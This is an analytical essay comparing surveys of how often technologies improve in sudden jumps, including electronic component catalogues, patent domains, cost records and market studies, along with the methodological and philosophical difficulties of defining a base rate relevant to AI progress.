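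Sempere had answered the point about transistors in an earlier exchange. He granted that the MOSFET was worse in its first years, but counted it because it was much better suited to miniaturisation. Another commenter supported Shah with data on a different metric from Sempere's, the cost of computation, which kept falling at practically the same rate around the time the MOSFET was invented.

Three jumps on Shah's list seem relevant to AI, or five if nuclear weapons and spaceflight are included. That is 6 or 10 per cent of all fifty technologies, but those figures would be too low as a rate for fields like AI. Shah set aside several jumps in areas that few people had been trying to improve, and the same test would also remove some of the 38 technologies without a big jump. Nobody has applied the test to those 38, but if half of the fifty technologies passed it, the rates would be 12 or 20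 per cent.

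## Electronic components: a population that can be listed

Distributors of electronic components publish catalogues that give a part number and measurements for every product. M'Hamdi and Jeong combined the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1.74 million product records to track how the best products on sale have improved since about 2000. In the 204 trends they kept, the best level improved by more than about a quarter in 11 per cent of years. These steps are far smaller than the jumps AI Impacts and Sempere were looking for. But the trends come from a list that other researchers can filter differently and recount, which is not possible with suggestions sent in over Facebook.

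### What counts as a trend and an advance

M'Hamdi and Jeong call each trend a capability, meaning one numerical attribute of one product subcategory, for which either higher or lower values count as better. Examples are the clock frequency of memory chips, where higher is better, and the current that leaks backwards through a Zener diode, where lower is better.

Each year's figure is the 99th percentile of the attribute among that year's new products, or the 1st percentile where lower is better, so only about 1 per cent of the products beat it. A year counts only if at least 40 products have a usable value, and a capability needs at least eight such years to be included. The frontier is the best yearly figure so far, so it never gets worse. An advance is a year in which the frontier improves by more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.26.

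Suppose the 99th percentile for memory chips is 200 megahertz in one year, 180 in the next and 260 in the third. The frontier is then 200, 200 and 260. It rises by a factor of 1.3 in the third year, or 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, so that year is an advance.

Using a percentile keeps a single mistyped entry from setting the frontier in a large category, but it can also delay or blur a real jump. The 99th percentile of 40 products is close to the best one, but in a category of 10,000, about a hundred products have to reach a new level before the frontier does.

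### From 907 candidates to 204 capabilities

M'Hamdi and Jeong listed every pairing of an attribute and a subcategory that might serve as a capability, then narrowed the list in several steps.

| Capabilities | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 907 |
| With enough data | 661 |
| With enough change | 722 |
| With both | 556 |
| Selected after review | 206 |
| Kept after a check of the measurements | 204 |

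A capability needed at least 1,000 products in its subcategory and at least 320 values of the attribute to have enough data. It also had to change by at least 0.15 logarithmic units, or about 1.4-fold.

The second requirement is a form of selection for jumps. It removed 105 capabilities that had enough data but had hardly changed. Those trends would have added many years to the denominator and few advances to the count, so leaving them out raises the rate. Still, this is milder than searching for suspected jumps, because the requirement depends on how much a capability changed, not how suddenly. A capability that improved by 5 per cent every year for ten years would meet it without a single advance.

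The review made the largest cut, removing 350 of the 556 remaining capabilities. The paper calls it a "semantic review", presumably a check that the numbers under one heading all mean the same thing and that the chosen direction of change is an improvement. Unlike the first two requirements, this step depends on judgement, and another reviewer might not have kept the same 206.

The last check removed two capabilities. In one of them, the current ratings of radio-frequency transistors, some entries gave the current a transistor can carry and others gave the current it leaks. Mixing the two could easily produce a huge false jump in the data, which is why somebody has to look at the entries.

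### How often the capabilities advanced

The 204 capabilities had 270 advances in 2,449 capability-years (equivalent to trend-years for the other surveys). That is 11 per cent a year, or 1.3 advances per capability over an average of 12 years.

The advances were spread fairly widely. The number of capabilities with one, two or more advances follows from M'Hamdi and Jeong's counts of the intervals between advances, because each capability has one fewer interval than advances.

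| Advances in the record | Capabilities | Total advances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0 |
| One | 95 | 95 |
| Two | 45 | 90 |
| Three or more | 21 | 85 |
| All | 204 | 270 |

By this count, 161 of the 204 capabilities (79 per cent) had at least one advance.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the change requirement affects the results. If the review had kept the same proportion of the 105 nearly flat capabilities as of the others, it would have included about 39 more, with perhaps 12 years each. If none of them had an advance, the yearly rate would fall from 11 to 9.3 per cent, and the share of capabilities with an advance from 79 to 66 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller, because a capability that moved by just under 0.15 units could still have had one advance, though not two, assuming that the screen measured change in the same frontier.

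Within this population, it is hard to make a better forecast than the 11 per cent. M'Hamdi and Jeong trained statistical models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. One model used four facts about the frontier's past, such as the time since the last advance. Another added twenty facts about the products and manufacturers in the market and did worse. In the 40 cases where the larger model estimated the chance of an advance at between 30 and 40 per cent, one followed only 10 per cent of the time.

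They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an advance, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The smaller model scored 0.0980 and the larger one 0.1048. Predicting 11 per cent every time would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than both. A forecaster would have needed to know that rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that a base rate from a well-defined population can be about as useful as a more detailed model.

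### Hand-picked and screened capabilities

M'Hamdi and Jeong also studied 29 capabilities that they had picked by hand. They found 63 episodes (unbroken runs of years with an advance), or 2.2 per capability. This is much higher than the 1.3 advances per capability in the screened set, and the difference in advances is even larger, because an episode can contain several. Of the 63 episodes, 49 lasted one year and the other 14 at least two, so there were at least 77 advances.

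But the hand-picked capabilities had longer records. According to the paper, there were 494 years in which their frontiers stalled. Adding the 77 years with an advance gives about 570 years, or 20 per capability.

| | Hand-picked | Screened |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 29 | 204 |
| Advances | at least 77 | 270 |
| Advances per capability | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Years per capability | about 20 | 12 |
| Advances per year | about 13% | 11% |

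The longer records therefore explain most of the gap. If the 494 years include only years with no gain, the records are even longer and the yearly rate for the hand-picked set is lower.

The rest of the gap may come from which years each set includes. The count for the screened set apparently leaves out the first four usable years of each capability, because the forecasting models require them as history. A running best rises most often at the start, when there are few earlier values to exceed. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) gives the chance that the nth value is a record as 1/n in the simplest case, where values vary at random around a constant level. In that case, the chance of a record is 50 per cent in the second year and 5 per cent in the twentieth.

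Under that rule, the chance averages 13 per cent a year over years 2 to 21 and 11 per cent over years 5 to 16. These figures match the observed rates by coincidence, since the rule counts records of any size and electronic components do improve over time. But the calculation shows that leaving out the early years could by itself produce a gap of this size.

Hand-picking therefore seems to have made little difference here. One likely reason is that the researchers were not collecting suspected jumps. Their 29 capabilities include the output current of low-dropout regulators (chips that hold a voltage steady), which hardly improved. The two sets also overlap, so we should expect some similarity.

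The length of the data series is a more general problem for yearly rates. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) examined 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, from finding better superconductors to winning data science competitions. New records accumulated faster than random draws would produce them, but more slowly than the number of attempts. In the model they fitted to this pattern, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n divided by its natural logarithm. Doubling the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 then multiplies the number of records by about 1.8.

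The formula does not apply directly to years, because it counts attempts and the number of new components varies from year to year. But if trends behave this way, a short record will tend to show more advances per year than a long one, even if the technologies are equally prone to large jumps.

### Advances that last a single year

Of the 63 episodes, 49 (78 per cent) last a single year. The share stays between 72 and 83 per cent for thresholds for an advance from 0.05 to 0.30 units (1.12-fold to twofold), and at 0.40 units (2.5-fold) all 18 remaining episodes last one year. M'Hamdi and Jeong take this as evidence that progress is concentrated in short bursts. They build on work by Sood and Tellis, who found that the performance of technologies often rises in steps.

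Chance alone would also produce a high share of single-year episodes, though. If each year had an independent 13 per cent chance of an advance, only 13 per cent of episodes would continue into a second year, and 87 per cent would last one year. The observed 78 per cent is somewhat lower, which suggests that advances cluster slightly. With only 18 episodes in about 570 years, chance alone would more often than not produce only single-year episodes.

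A second figure has a similar weakness. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79 per cent of the total gain. Steady progress would give 33 per cent, so the gains were uneven. But M'Hamdi and Jeong chose windows whose first year was unusually good, so the next two years would normally be more ordinary. They say that showing a distinctive pattern of bursts would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events. They also warn that a running best looks like a staircase whatever the process behind it.

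The screened set shows weak evidence that an advance becomes less likely the longer a capability has gone without one, but this evidence disappears in an analysis that allows for slow changes in the overall rate of advances. Yin and Wang's data show the same tendency much more clearly.

### What a catalogue adds

The catalogue's main advantage is that people who disagree about the rate can find out how much their disagreement matters. The code, the table of selected capabilities and the data behind the results are in a public repository. Readers can drop the change requirement if they object to it, or raise the threshold if they think 1.26-fold is too small a step.

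The catalogue still has the usual faults of a sampling frame; for example, it appears to contain duplicates. Low-dropout regulators have one category name on DigiKey's *Voltage Regulators* page and another on Mouser's *LDO Voltage Regulators* page. Both names appear among the 204 capabilities, each with its own trend for quiescent current, the small current the chip uses itself. The impedance of Zener diodes and the switching frequency of voltage regulators also seem to appear twice.

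Other capabilities are separate but closely related. The 204 capabilities come from 95 subcategories, one of which, MOSFETs (a common type of transistor), includes seven. Four of those seven are switching times, which a single improved design could shorten together. If capabilities in the same subcategory always advanced together, there would effectively be at most 95 independent trends, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly rate would widen from roughly 10–12 per cent to 9–13 per cent. This much overlap matters less here than in a survey of 38 trends, though advances that spread across subcategories would widen the interval further.

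The list is also incomplete and still growing. DigiKey advertises more than 17.5 million components (DigiKey, 2026), about ten times the number of records in the study, and added over 1.6 million products to its system in one year. So the population is closed only in the sense that the researchers worked from a fixed copy.

### Why the 11 per cent is not a rate of large jumps

The study covers only products on sale in one industry. A laboratory result does not count until somebody sells it, and by then competitors may have closed part of the gap. The rules also exclude the beginning of a technology, because a capability must have eight years with at least 40 products each to be included. Several of the big jumps on Sempere's list, such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight, introduced something that had not existed before, so this method could not have found them.

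AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress, and the number of years a 1.26-fold gain represents depends on how fast the technology improves. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Magee (2020) used patents to estimate that technologies improve by 1.9 to 228.8 per cent a year. A 1.26-fold gain takes about 12 years at the slowest rate and about two months at the fastest.

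The same holds within the catalogue. If a capability has improved tenfold in 20 years, a 1.26-fold gain is two years of progress, so if it arrives in one year, it is one year early. To be a century early, the capability would have to improve more than 100,000-fold in that year. A capability that barely passed the change requirement, with a 1.4-fold improvement in 20 years, would need only a 5.7-fold gain in one year to be a century early.

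The two methods also treat pauses differently. Because AI Impacts (2019) subtracts elapsed years, progress that only catches up with the trend is not a discontinuity. If a frontier normally gains 0.02 units a year, stands still for five years and then gains 0.12 in the sixth, it has made six years of progress in six years, so the jump's size is zero by AI Impacts' method. M'Hamdi and Jeong would count it as an advance. Gaps in the data can produce the same kind of jump, because the gain recorded for the first usable year after a gap includes all the progress made during it.

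Even within the study, a 1.26-fold improvement does not always represent the same change in performance. The gain of radio-frequency amplifiers is measured in decibels, which are already logarithmic. Increases from 10 to 13 decibels and from 30 to 33 decibels both double the power, but only the first counts as an advance.

Researchers could make the comparison with AI Impacts fairer by using the published data to convert each gain into years of progress at the earlier rate, then counting the gains of at least ten years. A 100-year threshold would be harder to apply because the catalogue's records cover only about two decades, so researchers would have to extrapolate a century of progress from them.

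## Patent classes, cost records and markets as lists of technologies

The component catalogue covers a single industry, so it cannot show how often jumps occur in technology generally. Researchers have compiled broader lists for purposes other than finding jumps. One covers nearly all US patents, another contains the costs of 53 technologies, and a third covers the technologies that compete in a few markets. None includes a count of jumps, and the two with real measurements seem to give conflicting evidence about whether progress is smooth.

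### Dividing the patents into domains

Magee, Anuraag Singh and Giorgio Triulzi divided the US patent system into 1,757 technology domains. A domain is a set of inventions that achieve one function using one body of knowledge. Magnetic and optical data storage, for example, do the same job but are separate domains because they use different physics.

The method uses the two classifications that US patents used to carry, the US patent office's own and an international one. The team paired each of 438 US classes with each of 648 international classes, giving 283,824 pairs, and looked for patents that belonged to both classes in a pair. More than half of the pairs are empty, but the US class for internal combustion engines and the international class for piston engines share 20,575 patents, so that pair became a domain.

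The team discarded any pair of US and international classes that shared fewer patents than chance would produce. Of the 5.08 million patents, 9,282 are in the US class for image projectors and 5,147 in the international class for switchboards. If the two classes were unrelated, about 9.4 patents would be in both by chance (9,282 × 5,147 / 5.08 million). Only two are, so the team discarded this pair. It then assigned each patent in several pairs to the largest one, and dropped pairs with fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 domains contain 97 per cent of the patents that the US office granted between 1976 and mid-2015.

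This is close to a complete list, but the number of domains still depends on how finely the patent offices divided their classes. Magee and colleagues mention that earlier work often matched particular technologies to subgroups narrower than the classes in their own study. The domains also differ in size. Semiconductor devices have 233,828 patents, while hammocks and other camping equipment have 115. A rate of jumps per domain would weight the two equally, while a rate per patent would give semiconductors about 2,000 times as much weight.

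The cut-off of 100 patents removed over 11,000 small pairs. These pairs hold only about 2 per cent of the patents, but the team acknowledges that they may include important emerging technologies. This matters for estimating how often jumps occur, because new technologies usually have few patents.

### Why the domains give no jump rate

A domain is a group of patents, but finding a jump requires a record of performance. Researchers have measured performance over long periods for about 30 domains, which together contain less than 15 per cent of the patents. Such measurements hardly exist for software and clinical medicine.

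For the other domains, Magee and colleagues inferred the rate of improvement from citations between patents. They calculated how central each patent is, meaning how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They compared the result with 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the citation network, and ranked each patent from 0 to 1 among those granted in the same year. A domain's score, X, is the average for its patents. In the measured domains, higher scores went with faster improvement, and the team fitted this relationship:

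yearly improvement = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × a statistical correction

An increase of 0.1 in X multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9. By these estimates, the average domain improves by 19 per cent a year, and more than 60 per cent of domains improve by less than 12.5 per cent.

The formula gives each domain one constant rate of improvement. A technology that improves by 20 per cent every year for ten years has the same average rate as one that stands still for nine years and then improves 6.2-fold in the tenth, so even a perfect estimate of that rate would not distinguish them. Trend lines drawn from these estimates would show no jumps in any of the 1,757 domains, because the method assumes steady exponential growth.

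The measured domains could contain jumps, but researchers studied those domains because performance data existed. They make up less than 2% of the full list. The 20 domains with the fastest estimated improvement all involve software, which has the fewest measurements to check the estimates against.

Patent data also leave out much of the history that other surveys cover. Of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust jumps, only the 1987 superconductor falls within the period of the data. The data also exclude inventions that companies and governments keep secret, and records that people break by spending more or building something bigger, with nothing new to patent.

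### How the 53 cost records were selected

Magee and colleagues justify the assumption of steady growth partly by citing *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which tested how well a technology's past costs predict its later ones. Most of the data came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, whose compilers searched the literature and took mainly what was available. Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies after removing near-duplicates, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

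Choosing technologies by what data were available produced an odd mix. Chemicals such as ammonia and polystyrene make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and their data stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The other 14 are four kinds of computer and electronic hardware, four energy technologies, three consumer goods, two foods and DNA sequencing. Low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, appears to be listed twice.

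The significance test is a bigger problem for anyone looking for jumps. It compares the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost with how much that fall varies from year to year. A jump increases both the average and the variation. If a technology's cost stays flat except for one sudden drop, the test statistic is exactly 1, however large the drop. The statistic had to be at least about 1.3 to pass, so the test would exclude such a technology.

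Steady progress before and after the jump helps only a little. If a record has n yearly changes, and one of them includes a jump worth s years of progress, then

test statistic = 1 + n/s

A record with 20 yearly changes and a jump of 100 years has a statistic of 1.2 and still fails the test. Only six of the 53 records are long enough to have passed with a jump that size. The test may not have removed any real jumps, because most of the 13 excluded technologies had hardly changed in cost. But finding no 100-year jumps among the other 53 would be little evidence that such jumps are rare, since the test would have screened out most records that had one.

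The sample is also small for such rare events. The 53 records add up to about 1,000 years of data. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 per cent a year, they should contain about one large robust jump, and would have an almost 40 per cent chance of containing none.

### Studying forecast errors instead of counting jumps

Farmer and Lafond did not count jumps. They studied how far costs departed from forecasts, using every departure, large or small. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

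log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of K. Shocks have a lasting effect, so if a new process halves the cost of a plastic, the next forecast starts from the halved cost. A jump in this model is just a very large shock, so the model needs no threshold for how large a shock must be to count as a jump.

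To test the model, they put themselves in the position of a forecaster at each possible date in the past. They estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes, then projected the cost up to 20 years ahead. If the model is right, a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past changes should have an average squared error of

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. With five past changes, the average squared error should be 1.2K² after one year and 30K² after ten. Researchers can pool forecasts for technologies as different as transistors and milk by dividing each error by the estimated K.

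This produced 6,391 forecasts, but far more of them come from long records than from short ones. The 79-year record for US milk provides 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total, while the record for sorbitol, a sweetener, provides three. The six longest records provide more than half. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight does not qualitatively change their results.

They left sudden changes of trend in the data, so the errors include any surprises these caused. The average squared error was about twice what the basic model predicts, which makes a typical error about 1.4 times the predicted size. They could match the errors by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. They chose the carry-over that fit the errors best, 0.63, which means that 63 per cent of a new shock is added again a year later. However, estimates from the individual records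 average only about 0.25, and the model fits poorly with that value.

Some of the carry-over probably arises because many of the cost figures are yearly averages. If a price halves from 100 to 50 on 1 July and stays there, the yearly averages are 100, 75 and 50. One sudden drop then looks like two smaller drops in successive years.

Large errors were more common than the basic model predicts, but mainly because errors were larger overall. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme shocks that occur more often than a normal distribution allows. When they simulated such shocks, the errors grew mostly in short-range forecasts, whereas the real errors were also larger than predicted in long-range ones. The one-year-ahead forecasts do show a slight hint of extreme shocks, since their real errors were at the upper edge of what even the model with carry-over allows.

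The test would have trouble detecting a few rare jumps, because five yearly changes give a poor estimate of K. After five unusually calm years, an ordinary shock looks very large. Under the model, about one error in 100 should exceed 4.6 times its estimated standard deviation for this reason alone, compared with about one in 240,000 if K were known exactly.

Taken literally, the model makes even moderate jumps practically impossible. The cost of solar panels fell by about 0.10 a year on a natural log scale, with a K of 0.15. A ten-year discontinuity in a single year would require a shock of 1.0, nearly seven times K, which would occur about once in 80 billion years under a normal distribution. AI Impacts found discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of its 38 trends. Either those trends behave very differently from solar panel costs, or extreme shocks are more common than the cost records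 can show.

### Choosing markets before technologies

Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis started from markets. Their first sample, in 2005, had 14 technologies in four markets, and the sample in *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis 2010) had 36 in seven. They define a market as a group of consumers with similar needs, and a technology as a platform based on its own scientific principle. In lighting, incandescence, fluorescence and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are therefore separate technologies, while replacing a carbon filament with a tungsten one is an improvement within incandescence.

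Sood and Tellis included every platform technology in each market, even those that stagnated or lost to a rival, which people rarely mention when asked for examples of sudden progress. Selection still enters through the choice of markets. For *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), a related study of 26 technologies, Sood, James and colleagues chose six markets partly for their long histories and wide variety of technologies. A market where one technology had never faced a rival would have been less suitable.

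For each technology, Sood and Tellis recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as the light a lamp gives per watt or the data a disk holds per square inch. They describe the typical pattern as sporadic, with long periods of no improvement followed by large gains. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead with a substantial improvement after almost 20 years.

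Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model that predicts the size of each step and the wait before it. For the median technology, the average wait is about four and a half years. The median of the average step sizes is a gain of nearly 70 per cent. The technologies range from incandescent lamps, which improve by about 12 per cent every 20 years, to optical fibre, which improves about ninefold every two years.

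They tested the model on the last five years of data for 25 of the technologies. Its median error was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasting no progress gave a median error of 0.24, better than three S-shaped curves (0.27 to 0.31) and much better than exponential growth (0.45). These figures are for the versions that used only the performance records. The forecast of no progress beat exponential growth, which is good evidence that many technologies have flat periods.

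A median error is weaker evidence about large jumps, because it hardly depends on how bad the worst forecasts are. In a version of the model that also used facts such as the number of competing technologies, the forecasts for LEDs were off by a factor of about four on average.

The flat periods also result partly from the method. Like the component catalogue, the records leave out anything not yet on sale, and Sood and colleagues assume no minor improvements between the steps they recorded.

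A technology can improve entirely in steps without ever having a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. As with the component advances, some of these steps only catch up with the trend. For incandescent lamps, a 12 per cent gain after a 20-year wait is exactly on trend. Other steps are too small. For optical fibre, ten years of progress at the usual rate would be a gain of more than 50,000-fold, so even a ninefold step is far from putting it ten years ahead.

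### How different the two pictures are

The cost records and the market samples are easier to compare with a single measure of unevenness, the standard deviation of the yearly changes divided by the average yearly change. A perfectly steady technology scores zero. For the cost records, this is K divided by the size of the drift. For a technology that improves in equal steps, with the same chance of a step every year, it is

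unevenness = √(average wait in years − 1)

Steps of different sizes would make the figure higher, so the performance figures below are rough minimums.

| Record | Average wait | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks, cost | – | 0.55 |
| Magnetic storage, performance | 1.25 years | 0.5 |
| Median of the 53 cost records | – | about 1 |
| Median of 25 performance records | 4.5 years | 1.9 |
| Incandescent lamps, performance | 19.7 years | 4.3 |

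The typical performance record is about twice as uneven as the typical cost record, but the cost records are not very smooth either. With an unevenness of 1 and normally distributed shocks, a cost that falls in the long run would still rise in about one year in six.

The choice of technologies could explain the whole difference. Unevenness ranges from 0.5 to 4.3 within the performance records, so a sample with more technologies like magnetic storage and fewer like lamps would look as smooth as the cost records. Magnetic storage, the clearest case of a technology in both samples, is almost equally uneven in both. This is only one technology, and unequal steps would raise its unevenness in the performance records, but it suggests that measuring cost does not automatically make progress look much smoother.

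In a 15-year record, Farmer and Lafond's significance test would tend to exclude technologies with waits of more than about nine years between steps. Four of the 25 performance records have waits that long, and removing them would lower the median unevenness only from 1.9 to 1.8.

Yearly averages could matter more. If sudden changes are equally likely at any time of year, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the yearly changes by about 18 per cent. That would lower the median for the performance records from 1.9 to about 1.5, closing more than a third of the gap with the median for the cost records.

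Costs and performance can also differ for reasons that are harder to quantify. A manufacturer can cut costs a little every year through cheaper materials, larger plants and better routines, while the best performance on the market changes only when a company launches a better product. Cost records can miss improvements entirely. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that television sets became much better over the years, which the cost of a set does not show. If picture quality suddenly doubled and the price stayed the same, their record would show no change.

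### Following a whole market

Both groups of researchers followed each technology separately. Merging the technologies' records into one for the whole market could hide or create jumps, as it did for tall structures and Atlantic crossings.

Competition can break a large step into smaller ones. Suppose the leading technology stands at 100 and later improves to 150 in one step, but a rival reaches 140 two years before it does. The market record then goes from 100 to 140 to 150, so the 50 per cent step becomes one of 40 per cent and one of 7 per cent. Competition also makes steps more frequent. If five technologies each take a step every four and a half years on average, one of them takes a step about every 11 months, although only some of these steps set a new market record. In computer monitors, liquid crystal displays overtook cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, cathode ray tubes regained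 the lead for a few years, and liquid crystal displays moved ahead for good in 2001.

A market record can also jump when a new technology enters ahead of the leader, as the Atlantic record did in 1919. Sood and Tellis call this an upper attack, and they call it a lower attack when the new technology starts behind. The number of jumps in a market record therefore depends partly on how often new technologies enter ahead of the leader, and by how much.

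## What the surveys share, and whether "all trends" can be defined

The surveys have little in common except that each took its cases from things people had already thought worth mentioning, listing, selling, patenting or measuring.

| Survey | Source of the list | Unit counted | Definition of a jump | Selection for jumps | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Suggestions of sudden progress | 38 metrics | At least 100 years ahead of a clear trend | Strong and deliberate | 32% of trends |
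| Sempere | Wikipedia's history of technology | 50 technologies and fields | A "big" change, in his judgement | Probably weak | 24% of technologies |
| M'Hamdi and Jeong | Two distributors' catalogues | 204 product attributes | A gain of more than about 1.26-fold in a year | Mild | 11% of years |
| Sood and colleagues | Six markets with long histories | 25 technologies | Any recorded step in performance | Mild | One step every 4.5 years |
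| Farmer and Lafond | Published costs | 53 technologies | None | Against large jumps | None |
| Magee and colleagues | US patents | 1,757 domains | None | Against small new fields | None |

More work could remove some of these differences. A yearly rate can be converted to a share if the length of the records is known. At 11 per cent a year, about 75 per cent of the component capabilities should advance at least once in 12 years, which is close to the 79 per cent that did. Anyone with the underlying data could apply one threshold to several surveys, and examining a random sample would show how strongly a list favours jumps.

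The difference in units is harder to remove. Aviation is a single entry on Sempere's list, while AI Impacts has separate trends for airspeed, transatlantic passengers and transatlantic military payloads. Comparing a rate for fields with a rate for metrics would require deciding how many metrics a field contains.

The surveys also differ in how they treat a technology's first appearance. AI Impacts excludes metrics that rise from zero, Sempere counts nuclear weapons and spaceflight as big jumps, and the component catalogue misses first appearances altogether.

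### Why the list of metrics has no end

A complete list of trends would need a rule for what counts as a metric. The obvious rule, counting anything measurable, would include far too much, such as AI Impacts' example of seltzer deliveries to one street. It would also include the number of people using a particular version of an operating system, which jumps on the day of its release even though the total number of operating system users hardly changes.

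Anybody can also make new metrics out of old ones. Dividing a bomb's explosive power per gram by the number of people needed to set it off, or by the number of wires in its fuse, gives a new metric with the same jump. The same method works on smooth trends, so the supply of both jumpy and smooth metrics is unlimited. A researcher who adds one jumpy metric for every smooth one will find a rate of 50 per cent, and a researcher who adds one for every nine smooth ones will find 10 per cent. Making their lists longer won't bring the two rates closer together.

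AI Impacts deals with this by excluding metrics that are convoluted, needlessly specific or of no concern to anyone. One example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which could jump if a rich person took an interest. AI Impacts adds that the number wouldn't have jumped if anybody had cared about it. But that is a prediction about how effort affects jumps, and researchers can't test it with a survey if they used it to decide which metrics to exclude.

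### Metrics that start at zero

Every technology was once absent, so every count of a technology starts at zero and later rises above it. That first increase is an infinite jump by AI Impacts' formula, as it is for the number of scooters of a given brand.

Such metrics would dominate the estimate if they were included. If AI Impacts had added 38 simple counts, such as the number of transatlantic cables, to its 38 trends, at least 50 of the 76 (66 per cent) would have had a large jump, compared with 32 per cent of the original list. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it is another choice about which metrics belong on the list.

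The choice matters more because, as AI Impacts considers, some metrics that start at zero may not be trivial. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised the most joy a roller coaster had ever caused from zero to some positive amount. The first aeroplane was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that size from flying machines as small as an albatross. The first AGI may likewise start high on a measure that matters.

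AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also show up in some broader metric that people were already tracking. For example, an AI that could transform the economy would improve the ability to turn resources into profit. This suggests replacing each metric that starts at zero with a measure of the broader goal that the technology serves.

The difficulty is that a technology usually serves several goals. The number of words telegraphed across the Atlantic started at zero in 1858. The first cable made an enormous jump if the goal was to send short messages quickly, but it may have made no progress if the goal was to send long ones.

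### Counting every metric equally

One way to avoid choosing would be to include every possible metric and weight them equally. A closely related idea is that two things are alike to the extent that they share properties. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that this idea makes every pair of things equally alike.

Suppose that every set of things defines a property, that of belonging to the set. In a world of three things, any two share exactly two properties: belonging to the pair itself and belonging to the set of all three. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this for predicates (descriptions such as "is white") and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling. Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that the name comes from the conclusion that an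 ugly duckling and a swan are just as similar as two swans.

Similarly, suppose engineers improve a machine four times, and a metric can record each improvement as either a small step or a large one. There are 2⁴ = 16 such metrics. They all rank the machine's versions in the same order and differ only in how much better each version scores than the last. Each improvement is a large step in exactly eight of the 16, whether it was a new source of power or a slightly better bearing. We therefore can't learn which improvements were sudden by counting all the metrics equally.

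It also gives no stable rate, because the rate for the same machine depends on which step sizes a metric can record. Fifteen of the 16 metrics (94 per cent) contain at least one large step. If a metric can also record a medium step, there are 81 metrics, and 65 of them (80 per cent) contain a large one.

This dependence on vocabulary connects the ugly duckling to Goodman's better-known puzzle about "grue". Grue is an invented colour word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about those examined later. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presents a general theorem that covers both puzzles.

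Ordinary metrics can disagree in the same way as the 16 metrics, most of which nobody would use. In an example from AI Impacts, guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second than at just under. If bullet speed rises steadily past 500, usefulness makes a huge jump even though speed does not. Both are natural things to measure, and both rank the guns in the same order.

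Despite these arguments, a metric's recorded values are a matter of fact once somebody has chosen the metric. For a given weight, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 times its power in 1945. But the share of metrics that jumped depends on which metrics are included.

The size of a jump is a partial exception, because it depends on how the researcher extends the past trend. Goodman points out that many curves pass through any set of points, so whatever value comes next will continue one of them. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was hundreds of years ahead of one curve and about a decade ahead of another.

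Blumson considers several ways out of the ugly duckling problem, and most have a counterpart for metrics. The problem doesn't depend on there being infinitely many possible properties. The argument also works with a finite number, as in the world of three things, so merely making the list of metrics finite would not help. Counting equivalent properties only once is not enough either. Blumson's version of the theorem already treats being triangular and being trilateral as one property, because anything that has one must have the other, and the conclusion still follows. For metrics, the same rule would merge speed in knots with speed in miles per hour, but it would keep cotton ginned per day and cotton ginned per worker per day separate, since one can change without the other.

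Another response is to accept only some properties as real. For technology trends, the equivalent would be a list of basic physical quantities, such as mass, energy and temperature. Such a list excludes the seltzer, but physics doesn't determine whether to divide energy by mass, volume or cost.

Blumson proposes counting shared properties but weighting them by how natural or important they are. This approach also works for technology trends, and AI Impacts already applies it crudely by giving unnatural metrics a weight of zero. Goodman had objected that importance changes with context. At an airport check-in desk, a pilot cares about the weight of the bags and a passenger about who owns them, so they will disagree about which bags are most alike. This objection is less damaging than it sounds for technology trends, because a general and an economist can each choose weights that suit their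 purpose. Their rates of jumps will differ and can both be correct, but neither is the rate for technology in general.

### The reference class problem

Even a forecaster with a clear purpose has to decide which past cases resemble the one at hand. Every case belongs to many classes, and the event being forecast occurs at different rates in different classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

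Even within the AI Impacts survey, estimates of the chance of a large robust jump in AI vary widely with the trends chosen. Such jumps occurred in all three transatlantic trends, 12 of the 38 trends overall and none of the six measures of product performance. Grace reports that neither of the two trends related to AI had a substantial discontinuity. Those two trends seem the most relevant, but the absence of a jump in both is compatible with a true share of trends with jumps of up to about 78 per cent. Broader classes contain more trends, but these are less like AI.

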